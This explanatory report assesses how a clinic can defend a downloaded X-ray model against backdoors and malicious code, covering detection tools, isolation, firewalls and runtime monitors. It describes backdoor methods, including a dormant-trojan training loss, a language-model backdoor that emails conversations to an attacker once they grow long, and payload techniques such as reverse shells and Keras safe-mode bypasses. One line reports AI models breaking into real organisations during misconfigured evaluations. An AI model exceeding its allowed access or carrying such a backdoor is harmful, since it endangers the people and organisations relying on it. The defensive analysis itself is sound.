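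| Sparse Backdoor, Choudhary and colleagues | Sparse PCA is hard; the original model is confident on nearly all inputs | Image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Efficient, white-box, comparing with a noisy harmless copy | Yes, in nine combinations |
| Frozen first layer, Bogdanov and colleagues | Nothing for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the secrecy of z | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | Any, white-box | Small demonstration |

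### What detection tools achieve

Most backdoors are much easier to find than these. Someone who poisons training data influences the weights only indirectly, and often leaves a visible difference between the network's internal responses to poisoned and clean examples. Many detection tools look for traces of this kind.

Neural Cleanse, a well-known tool, takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to any image. In a model without a backdoor, every label should need a fairly large change. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the tool flags the model. Neural Cleanse works well for stickers and other small patches, including the kind of trigger in BadNets, but can miss a pattern that covers the whole image. FeatureRE searches for triggers in the network's internal representation of the image, and UNICORN searches both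 the image itself and that representation.

Choudhary and colleagues ran all three tools on 90 models with the Sparse Backdoor and on 90 harmless copies with only the noise. The totals below are sums of their results for the nine combinations.

| Tool | Backdoored models flagged | Harmless copies flagged | Mean advantage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 | 0.14 |
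| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 0.21 |

Neural Cleanse flagged slightly more harmless models than backdoored ones. Choudhary and colleagues still reported an advantage of 0.14 because they averaged the absolute differences across combinations. With only ten harmless and ten backdoored models per combination, a tool that flagged a third of all models at random would score around 0.17 by the same method.

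UNICORN may have detected the Sparse Backdoor in some models. On traffic signs, it flagged five of the ten backdoored vision transformers and none of the harmless copies. On house numbers, it flagged nine of the ten backdoored ResNet-18 models but also four of the harmless ones. These results do not contradict the proof, which allows tests to work at any fixed size, but they are a reason not to treat the backdoor as undetectable in practice.

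These figures are a poor guide to how often the tools catch an ordinary backdoor, because the Sparse Backdoor is unusually hard to find. But the false alarms matter to any user. Suppose one model in 100 on a hub has a backdoor, and a tool catches all of them but also flags 34% of harmless models, the rate for Neural Cleanse here. Then only about 3% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. The clinic would reject many good models or, more likely, learn to ignore the warnings.

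The tools are also demanding to use. All three need the weights and a set of clean images, which the clinic has. The user must then run the search for every label, choose its settings, and decide how small a change is suspicious. That decision is harder for an X-ray model with two labels, because each label has only one other to compare with.

An expert could do all this and would probably catch a careless provider who used a simple patch. A clean report should therefore reassure the clinic about old or clumsy attacks, but much less about a provider who tested the model with the same public tools before publishing it.

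### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user might be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, just as people wash their hands without first checking them for germs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison and credits it to Or Zamir.

Their approach comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program P is meant to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, but gives a wrong result for a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants x + y can pick a random number u, use P to compute x + u and y − u, and then use P again to add the two results. The u cancels out, so the final answer is x + y if all three steps are correct.

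The three steps are all correct about 61% of the time, since 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. That is worse than asking once, but the user can repeat the procedure with a new u each time and take the most common answer. After 101 repetitions, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time. More importantly, the user gets the right answer even if x + y is a question P always gets wrong, because the user almost never asks P that question directly.

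The same idea works on a model if the correct answers follow a suitable rule. For example, if the correct answer is a linear function of the input, the user can compute the answer for one input from the answers for several others. The user can pick these other inputs at random so that each looks like ordinary data. The provider has corrupted only rare inputs, so the model will probably answer the random ones correctly.

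In this 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such methods work in three cases:

- **Fourier-heavy functions.** Roughly speaking, these are yes-or-no functions built from a small number of simple patterns. They include functions that depend on only a few inputs and decision trees with few levels. In this case, the method produces a complete clean model.
- **Linear functions.** The method cleans one answer at a time, which is cheaper than producing a new model.
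- **Polynomial functions.** The method again cleans one answer at a time.

The correct answers only have to be close to a function of one of these types. The user is then guaranteed essentially the same answers whether or not the original model had a backdoor. The guarantee holds for any backdoor that leaves the model accurate on average, and the user does not need to read the weights. The user can test average accuracy directly, and although this simple test fails to detect a backdoor, it checks the condition that the removal method needs.

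The obstacle is the assumption about the correct answers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method of this kind can work for every distribution of data, so some assumption is unavoidable. Nobody has shown that the correct reading of a chest X-ray is close to a linear function of its pixels, or to any of the other types. If it were, the clinic could probably train a small model itself and would not need a stranger's. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models in future.

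The clinic could more easily try randomized smoothing, which runs the model on several copies of an image, each with random noise added, and combines the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove that this neutralises any backdoor that changes the image by much less than the noise does. Smoothing works on a finished model and takes only a short program.

But the provider may also know about smoothing and design a backdoor that needs a larger change to the image. It can also corrupt the model's answers for every image near its target, so the noisy copies all get the wrong answer. For this reason, the 2024 paper concludes that smoothing is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors. Stronger noise would force the provider to make more visible changes, but on an X-ray the noise could also hide the small shadow that makes a case urgent.

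### Repeating the training

A user who commissions a model can check providers against each other by dividing the training into parts and sending the same part, with the same data, settings and random numbers, to more than one provider. Honest providers should return the same result, apart from small rounding differences between machines, so a larger disagreement shows that somebody has cheated. If the user has only two results, they need at least one more to tell which provider cheated.

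Because the user supplies the random numbers, replication would also prevent the random-features backdoor of 2022. Replication fails if all the providers who repeat a part are working together. If half of the providers in a large pool are malicious and the user picks at random, the chance that all the chosen providers are malicious is 25% with two providers and about 3% with five.

A provider could give a cryptographic proof that it trained the model correctly, so the user would not have to repeat the training to check it. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. They add that it suits a user who knows how to train the model and only lacks computing power. A user who also relies on the provider's expertise would not know what the proof should cover.

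The clinic cannot use either method on its X-ray model. It has no training data to send out and no record of the settings or random numbers used in training, and it cannot trust an anonymous account to supply them truthfully. Even with honest records, the clinic would have to pay to repeat the training, and would then no longer need the downloaded model.

### Asking several models

Voting is the most practical of these protections for a non-expert with a finished model. The clinic could download three X-ray models from different providers, run every image through all of them, and use the majority answer. This requires no training, unlike the voting defence by Dawson and colleagues, in which the user must train a model for each contributor.

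Suppose three models are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent. If none has a backdoor, the majority vote is right 99.3% of the time. If one has a backdoor and the image contains its trigger, the vote is still right when both of the other models are right, which happens about 90% of the time. The backdoored model alone would always give the wrong answer for such an image.

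The models' mistakes will not be fully independent, because a faint shadow is hard for all of them to detect. The providers may not be independent either. One person can open three accounts and publish three models with the same trigger. Two honest publishers may both have started from the same backdoored model, and some backdoors survive such reuse. The clinic should look for models with different architectures and training data, although it must rely on the providers' claims about where the data came from.

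For deciding which X-rays a doctor should see first, treating an image as urgent whenever any of the three models flags it may work better than a majority vote. A single malicious model then cannot hide an urgent case, but there will be more false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 5% of routine images as urgent, the three together could wrongly flag about 14%, again assuming that their mistakes are independent. A malicious model could also flood the doctor with false alarms, but staff would notice this much sooner than a missed case.

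Somebody has to install three packages instead of one and make sure that each model receives images in the format it expects. An ordinary IT technician can do this without analyzing any weights. However, the vote only protects against wrong answers. Each extra package gives another unknown provider a chance to deliver malicious code, so the clinic should run each model separately. Otherwise, malicious code in one package could change the answers of all three.

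## What do isolation and firewalls stop?

Isolation can prevent much of the harm from malicious code and keep the provider from accessing the model after delivery, but it cannot stop a backdoor in the weights from producing a wrong answer. "Isolated" can describe either a program with few permissions or a computer with no network connection, so it helps to look at each layer of protection separately.

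The table covers five layers and six things a provider may want after delivery. Each row shows what happens if the clinic uses only that layer. "Mostly" means the layer closes the usual routes but leaves an unusual one open, and "partly" means at least one common route stays open.

| Does this layer prevent the provider from... | Running code on loading | Receiving data | Sending commands | Querying the model | Altering the weights | Causing wrong answers on triggers |
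|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File format that holds only data | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Restricted process or container | No, but it limits the harm | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Blocked outbound traffic | No | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Blocked inbound traffic | No | No | Partly | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Physical disconnection | No | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No |

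### File formats that hold only data

Python's pickle format, which many models still use, stores instructions for rebuilding the model, and these instructions can start any program. Safetensors and ONNX files store only data. A safetensors file holds weights, and an ONNX file describes the model as a series of mathematical operations from a fixed list, so loading either should not run the provider's code.

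However, a file of weights can't run without code for the architecture, and the risk returns if the user gets that code from the same provider. Siddiq and colleagues found that 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face (1.74%) included custom code for their models. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two other hubs. A clinic that refuses custom code would still have many models to choose from.

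Siddiq and colleagues also searched this code for weaknesses. On Hugging Face, one analysis tool flagged code in 7.7% of the repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings were "assert" statements, which programmers use to check that a condition holds. Most matches in a search for malware signatures were to a 3D graphics file format. These results suggest careless programming more than malice. None of the five hubs in the study fully sandboxed custom code, so users who allow it to run have to isolate it themselves.

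A model file that appears to contain only data can also cause code to run. Keras saves a model's architecture as text that names each layer. In 2025, Digregorio and colleagues found that this text could also name an ordinary Python function, such as one that runs operating-system commands. Keras would then call the function while loading the model, even in safe mode. Keras's developers then limited what a file could name, but Digregorio and colleagues got round this by using Keras's own functions to switch safe mode off. Google's security team told them that a truly safe mode was not really possible in Python, because "models are code". ONNX is harder to abuse because it allows only a limited set of operations, but it cannot represent every model.

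If the format works as intended, the package contains no payload that could send data out, take commands or change the weights. The table gives "partly" for these three aims because the format does not close any connections, and an intruder who gets in another way could still do all three. Anyone who can reach the model can still query it, and a backdoor in the weights still loads.

### Restricted processes and containers

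An operating system can run a program under an account with few permissions. A container goes further by giving the program its own limited view of the machine's files. The clinic can also cap how much memory and processor time the container uses, which helps if the model is built to slow the server down.

Malicious code in the package still runs when the model loads, but isolation limits what it can reach. Without isolation, the code has all the permissions of the person who started the program. In a container that holds only the model and the current X-rays, it cannot read patient records stored elsewhere on the server. It can still read the X-rays, because the model needs them, and can send them out if the container has network access. An attacker who sends commands to the code controls only what is inside the container.

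Containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw there can let a payload escape. A virtual machine is usually a stronger barrier because it has its own operating system.

The clinic can protect the weights on disk by making the model's files read-only, but a payload in the same program could still change the copy in memory. The container does not restrict who may send images to the model, and it does not change the model's answers.

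### Blocked outbound traffic

A firewall checks each connection against a list of rules, which usually specify the source and destination addresses, the type of traffic and which side opened the connection. Blocking outbound traffic stops the server from opening connections to the outside.

Many payloads contact their author. A "reverse shell" opens a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's and lets the attacker type commands through it. A firewall that blocks only inbound traffic would allow this because the victim's machine opens the connection. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a fake Qwen2 model on Hugging Face that contained a reverse shell. Blocking outbound traffic would have cut the attacker off, but the code would still have run and could have been written to delete files instead.

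The block has to cover all outbound traffic except the few connections the clinic needs. Ali and Case also traced the payload hidden in files named like adapter weights. It collected details about the machine and its users, then sent them out through port 443, which ordinary encrypted web traffic uses. A firewall that allowed web browsing from the server would probably have let this through. A payload can also leak data inside the domain names it looks up, so the clinic should block those lookups too. The remaining exception is the connection that carries the model's results to the staff.

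Blocking outbound traffic stops a payload from fetching commands, but someone who can connect from outside can still send them. It also does not prevent queries, because a firewall normally allows replies on connections opened from outside. The block stops the server from automatically downloading altered weights, but a payload could already contain the changes.

### Blocked inbound traffic

Blocking inbound traffic stops outsiders from opening a connection to the server. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, tested an attack that relies on such a connection. While in use, the model adds the attacker's key to the list of keys the machine accepts for login and sends the attacker the user's account name, which lets the attacker log in remotely. An inbound block stops the login even if the model has already added the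 key.

A firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop a payload from running, since the clinic brought the package in itself, or from sending data out. It stops an attacker from connecting to send commands, but not from sending them through a reverse shell. It also stops an outsider from logging in and editing the weights, but not a payload or an update from changing them.

Direct queries from the provider also fail. The table entry is "mostly" because the firewall has to let images in from the imaging system, and an image prepared by an outsider might arrive that way.

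### Physical disconnection

A computer with no network connection is often called "air-gapped". Its user has no firewall rules to misconfigure, and nobody can query it, log in to it or receive data from it over a network.

The clinic still has to carry the model in on a disk or USB drive, and the payload comes with it. If staff also use a drive to move images and results, the payload can hide data on that drive that later reaches a connected computer, and commands could come back the same way. This is much harder for the provider than using a network, especially if the provider doesn't know which clinic has the model. But the payload can delete files, change the weights or stop the model from working without any contact with the provider.

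An air gap is also awkward for a model that decides which X-rays a doctor should see first. Carrying each image to the server by hand might take more time than the model saves. The clinic would more likely use a small separate network that connects the server only to the imaging system and the staff's workstations.

### Why a firewall does not stop a wrong answer

Suppose an urgent X-ray contains the trigger. The firewall lets it in because it comes from the imaging system, as the rules require. The model labels it "routine" and sends a doctor's workstation the same message it would send for a healthy patient, which the rules also allow.

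Some firewalls check the content of messages as well as their source and destination, which can catch known malware or a file of the wrong type. But to block the wrong label, the firewall would have to detect that the X-ray was urgent, and the clinic installed the model because it had no other automatic way to do that.

The other layers do not help either, because they restrict where the model's code and data can go but do not change what the model computes. The last column of the table is therefore "no" in every row.

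### Scanners and runtime monitors

The clinic can also look for a code payload before it uses the model. Static scanners search the package for dangerous functions without running it. Runtime monitors load the model in a controlled environment and record its requests to the operating system, for example to open a file, start a program or connect to another machine.

Two monitors from 2026 use opposite approaches. Ali and Case's ModelShield looks for 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. In one pattern, a model opens and reads a private login key, then connects to an outside address and sends data there. Reading the key alone does not raise an alarm, because legitimate software sometimes opens sensitive files.

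MOAT, by Digregorio and colleagues, instead lists what a machine-learning framework normally does while it loads or runs a model, and flags everything else. The researchers derived the list's 27 distinct entries by running 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. MOAT would flag a model that contacts a remote server while loading from a local file, even if nobody had seen that attack before.

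Ali and Case compared several tools on a collection of 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones:

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models caught | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static scanner | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| PickleScan | Static scanner | 79 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelAudit | Static scanner | 82 of 84 | 91 of 252 |
| PickleBall | Allows only the functions a model should need | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 |
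| ModelShield | Runtime monitor | 47 of 84 | 0 of 252 |

Most of ModelShield's 37 misses posed little danger. In 23 cases the payload ran but did something harmless, such as printing a message. Four payloads failed before doing anything, and one model had no payload. The other nine are more worrying because they could have worked on a different computer. They needed Windows or software that was missing from the test machine. ModelShield caught five of them once Ali and Case had installed the missing software.

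MOAT's results on nearly the same collection also depend on what counts as malicious. It flagged no harmless models, but by the original labels it missed 21 of 80 malicious ones. Digregorio and colleagues relabelled those 21 as harmless, mostly because they only printed messages, which left MOAT with no misses. The relabelling is reasonable if "malicious" means harming the computer, but a cautious user might still reject a model that runs unexpected code, even if the code is harmless.

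Both groups also scanned public hubs. ModelShield found 41 malicious models among 145,000, all of them on Hugging Face, though Ali and Case describe only two as real-world malware. Static scanners caught between 12 and 38 of the 41. This comparison favours ModelShield because it leaves out any malicious model that ModelShield missed.

A fairer test used 10,000 of the models. The static scanners together flagged 565, and a manual check confirmed that eight were malicious. ModelShield found five of those eight and missed three, but the scanners raised about 70 false alarms for every malicious model they caught. A clinic could not investigate that many warnings, although it would only need to check the few models it was considering.

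MOAT flagged 23 of 77,974 model files from Hugging Face, and all 23 were malicious. We don't know how many it missed, because nobody checked the rest by hand. The scan also covered only loading, but 19 of ModelShield's 41 models did their harm while running.

The monitors were especially good at detecting disguised payloads. ModelShield detected all 29 variants of known tricks for getting past scanners, such as hiding the payload in a compressed file, while the best static scanner detected 19. MOAT detected all 31 attacks that Digregorio and colleagues built or collected, without any rules written for those attacks.

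Monitoring takes longer than scanning, but not long enough to matter for a single check before installation. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 2.3 seconds for ModelScan, and finished 90% of models within 35.5 seconds. MOAT took 0.1 to 2.3 seconds to set up, and its recording added 3.2 seconds on average in the slowest case.

A payload can evade a monitor by waiting for a certain date or input, much as a backdoor evades an accuracy test. ModelShield runs models on artificial inputs, which are unlikely to include the one that triggers the payload. MOAT has no defence against payloads that check whether they are being monitored, though Digregorio and colleagues know of no model on a hub that does this. Neither monitor checks for wrong predictions.

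It would be easiest for the clinic if the hub ran both kinds of tool on every upload. Digregorio and colleagues estimate that an experienced analyst needs one or two working days to add a new framework to MOAT. That is little work for a hub, but a clinic without such an analyst couldn't do it.

### Changing the model after delivery

The threat model assumes that the provider can no longer alter the weights once the model is behind a firewall. *Dormant Neural Trojans* (Fu, Kiourti and Li, 2022) describes a backdoor that a provider could use if this assumption were false. The backdoor does not respond to its trigger until somebody makes a small, secret change to the weights.

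Call the delivered weights θ and the secret change δ. The provider trains the network to behave well in both forms, except that the changed version obeys the trigger. Training minimises the sum of four errors:

L = L₁(clean images, correct labels; θ) + λ₁L(trigger images, correct labels; θ) + λ₂L(clean images, correct labels; θ + δ) + λ₃L(trigger images, attacker's label; θ + δ).

The numbers λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ weight the last three error terms. The first two terms make the delivered network accurate even when the trigger is present. The third keeps the network accurate on ordinary images after the change, and the fourth creates the backdoor.

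The change can be tiny. Fu and colleagues altered one weight in a network for handwritten digits and five in networks for small photographs and traffic signs:

| Images | Weights changed | Clean accuracy, before and after | Trigger images given the attacker's label, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 99.07%, 99.01% | 12.98%, 100% |
| Small photographs | 5 | 77.4%, 76.8% | 8.66%, 98.38% |
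| Traffic signs | 5 | 89.92%, 89.96% | 0.79%, 99.93% |

The figures before the change are above zero because some of the trigger images belong to the attacker's class and the network sometimes misclassifies others as that class.

Before the change, even a user who knew the trigger could not have activated the backdoor. Fu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and a similar tool, TABOR, on models for four image datasets. Both tools identified the attacker's label every time in ordinary BadNets models but never in the dormant ones, which had no active trigger to find. The evidence is limited because the researchers ran each test only once.

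However, the attacker needs access that a malicious provider normally loses once the model is delivered. An attacker could log in to the server and edit the file, or persuade the user to install an update. Fu and colleagues also mention Row Hammer, a technique in which a program reads parts of the computer's memory so rapidly that neighbouring bits flip. The program has to run on the same machine as the model, or at least share its memory.

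If the clinic blocks inbound traffic, runs no code from the provider and refuses updates, this backdoor should stay dormant. If it only blocks the network, a payload in the package could itself change the weights after the clinic finishes testing. Checking the file's hash each time the model loads would detect a change on disk, but not one made in memory afterwards.

A payload with that much control could also replace the model's answers directly. A dormant backdoor helps the attacker mainly because it survives an inspection of the weights and needs only a few changes later.

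Some backdoors become active when the user changes the model. Fu and colleagues describe earlier work on "hibernated" backdoors, which become active when the user fine-tunes the model. Others become active when the user rounds the weights. Isolation does not stop either kind because the provider needs no access, but a clinic that runs the model exactly as delivered would not activate them.

### The confinement problem

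Computer scientists studied how to run a stranger's program on private data long before anyone downloaded neural networks. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson described a customer who gives private data to a service program and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to anyone else, including the program's owner.

Lampson distinguished three ways the data could escape. The program might store them in a file that its owner can read later. It might hide information in a legitimate channel, such as the amount it bills for its work. Or it might use a covert channel, a path that nobody meant for communication. For example, the program could alternate between heavy and light work, and another program on the same machine could read the pattern from its own slowdowns.

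A firewall closes many of these paths but has to leave the legitimate ones open. The clinic cannot block the model's answers without making the model useless.

*Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes two systems, Ryoan and Chiron, that try to confine a provider's code when it runs on a machine the customer does not control. Both use an enclave, an area that the processor shields from the machine's owner and the rest of the computer, including the operating system. In Intel's version, SGX, the customer can check remotely which code the enclave started with, a process known as attestation.

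An enclave alone would protect the provider's code from outsiders, but the customer distrusts that code. Ryoan therefore puts the code in a sandbox inside the enclave, checks it at load time, and lets it communicate with the outside only through the sandbox. The customer never sees the provider's code but can inspect the sandbox, which is public.

Chiron adapts Ryoan for customers who have data but not the expertise to train a model. The provider's secret code chooses the architecture and settings, while standard public software does the training. The finished model goes into another enclave, locked with a key that the provider does not have, so only the customer can query it. The customer gets black-box access and never learns how the model works.

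Chiron protects the customer's training data, queries and answers from the provider, and the provider's methods from the customer. Both parties have to trust the sandbox, Intel's hardware and the service that confirms the attestation. The customer must also trust the public training software. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their sandbox does not remove the hardware's covert and side channels, such as the timing of memory use.

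They also accept that the provider may train a bad model. They expect the customer to test its accuracy on held-out data, but like the clinic's own test, this would not reveal a backdoor. They warn that a maliciously designed model could reveal its training data in response to certain queries. Chiron deals with this by letting only the customer query the model, so the protection would weaken if the customer opened it to the public.

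The clinic owns its server, so it does not need an enclave to protect its data from the machine's owner. It could use a sandbox like Ryoan's to confine the package, though an ordinary container with no outside connections would be easier to set up. Chiron would let a company train a model on a clinic's X-rays without seeing them, but the company could still deliver a model that gives wrong answers.

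### Can a non-expert set this up?

The clinic's firewall has to block everything except incoming images and outgoing results. An ordinary IT technician can set this up with only a few rules, but several simple mistakes would undo it. Someone might open the firewall to install software and forget to close it, or leave a wireless connection switched on. A maintenance company might have its own remote access to the server.

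Research on a related problem, loading models safely, suggests that such mistakes are likely. Siddiq and colleagues analysed 612 online discussions about the settings that allow a model's custom code to run. Some developers thought the setting only allowed descriptive information to load, and others confused it with choosing a version of the model. Some were reluctant to turn on the setting, so they edited the model's files or the software library to make the model load without it. People mostly write such posts when something has gone wrong, so the study does not show how common these errors are. But the people making them were software developers, and a clinic's staff would probably find the settings harder to understand.

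Even the right setting can fail to protect a user. Digregorio and colleagues found in 2025 that Keras ignored safe mode, without warning, when it loaded a file in its older format. Keras's developers fixed this in version 3.11.3, but a server without internet access won't get the fix automatically. The clinic should therefore install current software before disconnecting the server, and install later security updates by hand from the software's official source.

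Specialists also make mistakes with isolation. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations.

The clinic can find many configuration errors by testing the server before using real patient data. A technician can try to open an outside website, look up an internet name and reach other clinic computers from the server, then try to connect to the server from outside. All of these attempts should fail. The tests are worth repeating after every network change, since the change may break a correct configuration.

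Loading the model for the first time is another useful test. Siddiq and colleagues counted 3,803 places where custom code on Hugging Face downloaded further files from the hub unsafely. A model that needs such a download will fail behind the firewall, even if its provider is honest, and staff may be tempted to open the connection. They should find another model or download the missing files on a separate computer, because opening the firewall then would give a payload the network access it needs.

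Using several layers makes a single mistake less serious. If the firewall accidentally allows outbound traffic but the clinic has loaded only weights in a safe format, there should be no payload to use the connection. If a payload gets in but the firewall works, the payload has no direct way to contact the provider. If each layer has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. The real risk is probably higher, because the same technician may set up both.

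## How can a backdoor be triggered once the provider is shut out?

A backdoor does harm only if its trigger reaches the model. While the clinic's firewall works, the provider cannot send the X-ray model an image, so the trigger has to arrive some other way. According to the documentation of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, a trigger should be rare in normal use and is most useful if the attacker can control it. It can also be something that occurs naturally, but only at times when the attacker knows what they want the model to do. A natural trigger suits an isolated model because the provider doesn't have to do anything after delivery.

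| Route | What the provider needs | Network control that affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that outsiders supply | A way to submit an image, document or application | Blocking outside sources, if the user can do without them |
| Physical objects | A person or thing in front of the camera, scanner or other sensor | None |
| An accomplice | Someone who is allowed to use the system | None at the firewall; logins inside the network limit who can submit inputs |
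| Conditions in ordinary use | Knowledge, before delivery, of what ordinary use looks like | None for the trigger; blocking outbound traffic limits some of the consequences |
| Training by the user | A user who fine-tunes the model, and usually a trigger afterwards | None |

### Inputs from outsiders

Many organisations install a model to process what strangers send them. The bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example has to let loan applications through its firewall, so the dishonest provider or its customers can trigger the backdoor by applying for a loan.

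Documents can carry a trigger too. *BadCLM* (2024) describes a backdoor, triggered by short strings of letters such as "mn" and "cf", in language models that read clinical notes. To use it against a hospital, an attacker would need to get a trigger into a patient's notes, perhaps through a referral letter that staff copy into the record.

Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, assume that the attacker can add the trigger to an image when the model is in use. They studied backdoors in models for chest X-rays and tissue samples, using a trigger that combined faint noise over the whole image with a small patch in the bottom-left corner. On one collection of COVID-19 X-rays, the backdoored MedCLIP model gave the attacker's label to 99.6% of images with the trigger. Its accuracy on clean images was 81.3%, compared with 82.2% without the backdoor.

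*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker using a digital trigger like this one needs access to the system that processes the images, which is a demanding assumption. The clinic gives outsiders no such access, except when a patient brings a disc of earlier scans. An outsider could have set every pixel of those scans, and once staff load them into the imaging system, the firewall treats them like any other image.

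### How often can outsiders reach a model?

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who build AI systems what third parties could access. They recruited participants between April and July 2023 through social media, online communities and personal contacts. About three-quarters worked for companies based in Europe or North America, 15.5% worked in healthcare, and just over half had models in production.

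| What a third party could reach | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Inputs to the deployed model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| The model's outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

The remaining participants did not answer or gave another reply. A quarter of the sample (25.1%) allowed no outside access to any of the four.

An attacker who poisons someone else's training data and later submits a trigger needs access to both the data and the deployed model. Only 4.7% of participants in a study by Grosse and colleagues reported a system that allowed this. Of the 32 backdoor papers the study compared with its results, 20 assume that the attacker can alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, but few participants took that share of their data from public sources. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume too much about what an attacker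 can do.

This criticism applies much less to a malicious provider, who does not need access to the user's training data. Outsiders could submit inputs to 39.5% of systems, which is the more relevant figure for the provider. Query limits also do not help much, because a provider who knows the trigger may need only one attempt, while some attacks on a finished model need hundreds.

The survey may underestimate the danger, because Grosse and colleagues counted both clients and employees as insiders. A clinic's patients might therefore not count as third parties, although any of them could bring in a disc. Participants could also only report access they knew about. But the survey may overestimate the danger too, because someone who can submit an input can't necessarily submit one with a working trigger. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points.

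The 2023 survey's figures are also three years old. Since then, many companies have connected language models to email, shared documents and web pages, all of which can contain text written by outsiders. The share of systems that outsiders can reach has probably risen, though the survey is too old to show whether it has.

### Objects in front of the sensor

An attacker who cannot alter an image file may still be able to alter what the camera sees. Gu and colleagues did this by sticking a yellow note on a stop sign. Wenger and colleagues tested seven ordinary objects as triggers for face recognition, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and earrings, using 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers.

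With a quarter of the training data poisoned, six of the seven objects triggered the backdoor at least 98% of the time on one network. Earrings triggered it only 69% of the time, because the network relied little on anything beyond the face. Digitally moving the earrings onto the face raised the success rate to 99%. A backdoor trained on pictures with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas also responded to the real objects, so a provider would not need to photograph anyone.

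Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that a backdoor trained with a trigger of fixed appearance and position becomes far less effective when either changes. This does not contradict Wenger and colleagues' result, because they trained on photographs from many settings and also shifted and rotated them. A provider who controls the training can do the same.

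The timing of a physical trigger is harder to control. *FIGhost* (2025), a study of traffic signs, notes that such a trigger affects every target once it is in place. A sticker on a stop sign could mislead every passing car that runs the backdoored model, including any the attacker wanted to spare. Other researchers have used laser pointers as triggers, which an attacker can switch on from a distance.

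The trigger can also be an everyday arrangement of objects. *FlowHijack* (2026) describes backdoors in models that control robots, with triggers such as an upside-down cup in a kitchen or an open drawer in a desk. An intruder could turn the cup over to trigger the backdoor, but someone washing the dishes could also trigger it unintentionally.

At the clinic, the sensor is the X-ray machine. A dense object on the patient's body would appear in the image, and network controls would not prevent this. The patient would have to wear or carry the object, knowingly or not, but staff normally ask patients to remove metal. We cannot infer from the face recognition results how well this kind of trigger would work on X-rays.

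### An accomplice among the users

According to *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), backdoor research commonly assumes that the attacker and the user are the same person or work together. This is reasonable for a public chatbot, which anyone can query, but the provider of an isolated model has to find someone with permission to use it.

A clinic staff member with access to the imaging system could add a digital trigger to a chosen patient's scan. The firewall would let the image through. Individual logins and a record of changes to images would make this riskier for the accomplice.

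Recruiting an accomplice is also risky for an anonymous provider, since the accomplice might expose them. An accomplice with enough access to trigger the backdoor could often do the same harm without it, for instance by swapping two patients' images. The backdoor mainly helps disguise sabotage as a mistake by the model.

### Conditions that arise in ordinary use

Wen and colleagues built a backdoor for language models that responds to the length of the text instead of its content. A language model must track where each word is in a text, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but mean different things. Training can link this position information to a harmful behaviour. In tests on sorting news articles, 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the backdoor work about 91% of the time on average.

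Conversations get longer as people talk, so an innocent user can activate this backdoor without typing anything the attacker wrote. Wen and colleagues tested this with a model trained to produce a command that would email the conversation to the attacker. They counted an attempt as successful if the command had the right form and its text matched the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of the conversation.

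| Length of conversation | Conversations tested | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75% |

Seven hundred tokens is about a page of English, so many conversations would reach that length. However, the attack failed in a quarter of the longest conversations, and there were only 32 of those. Wen and colleagues call the attack a proof of concept, not a reliable way to steal data. Without email or another outside connection, the attack is less direct, although the model can still reveal private text in its answer.

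Further training weakened a related backdoor without removing it. Wen and colleagues trained a model to reveal its operator's instructions when the input was long enough, then fine-tuned it on an unrelated task. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time.

The clinic's model reads one image at a time, so the length of a conversation can't be the trigger. Its provider would have to use either a feature that appears in X-rays by chance, such as an unusual body shape or the marks of a particular make of scanner, or a date. A date would work only if it is printed on the image or the package contains code that reads the computer's clock.

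A backdoor can even activate by chance, without a trigger. In *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020) trained networks to give the attacker's label whenever one particular neuron was switched off. Many networks switch off random neurons during training, a technique called dropout. Salem and colleagues kept dropout running after training, with each neuron having only a 0.1% chance of being off for any given input.

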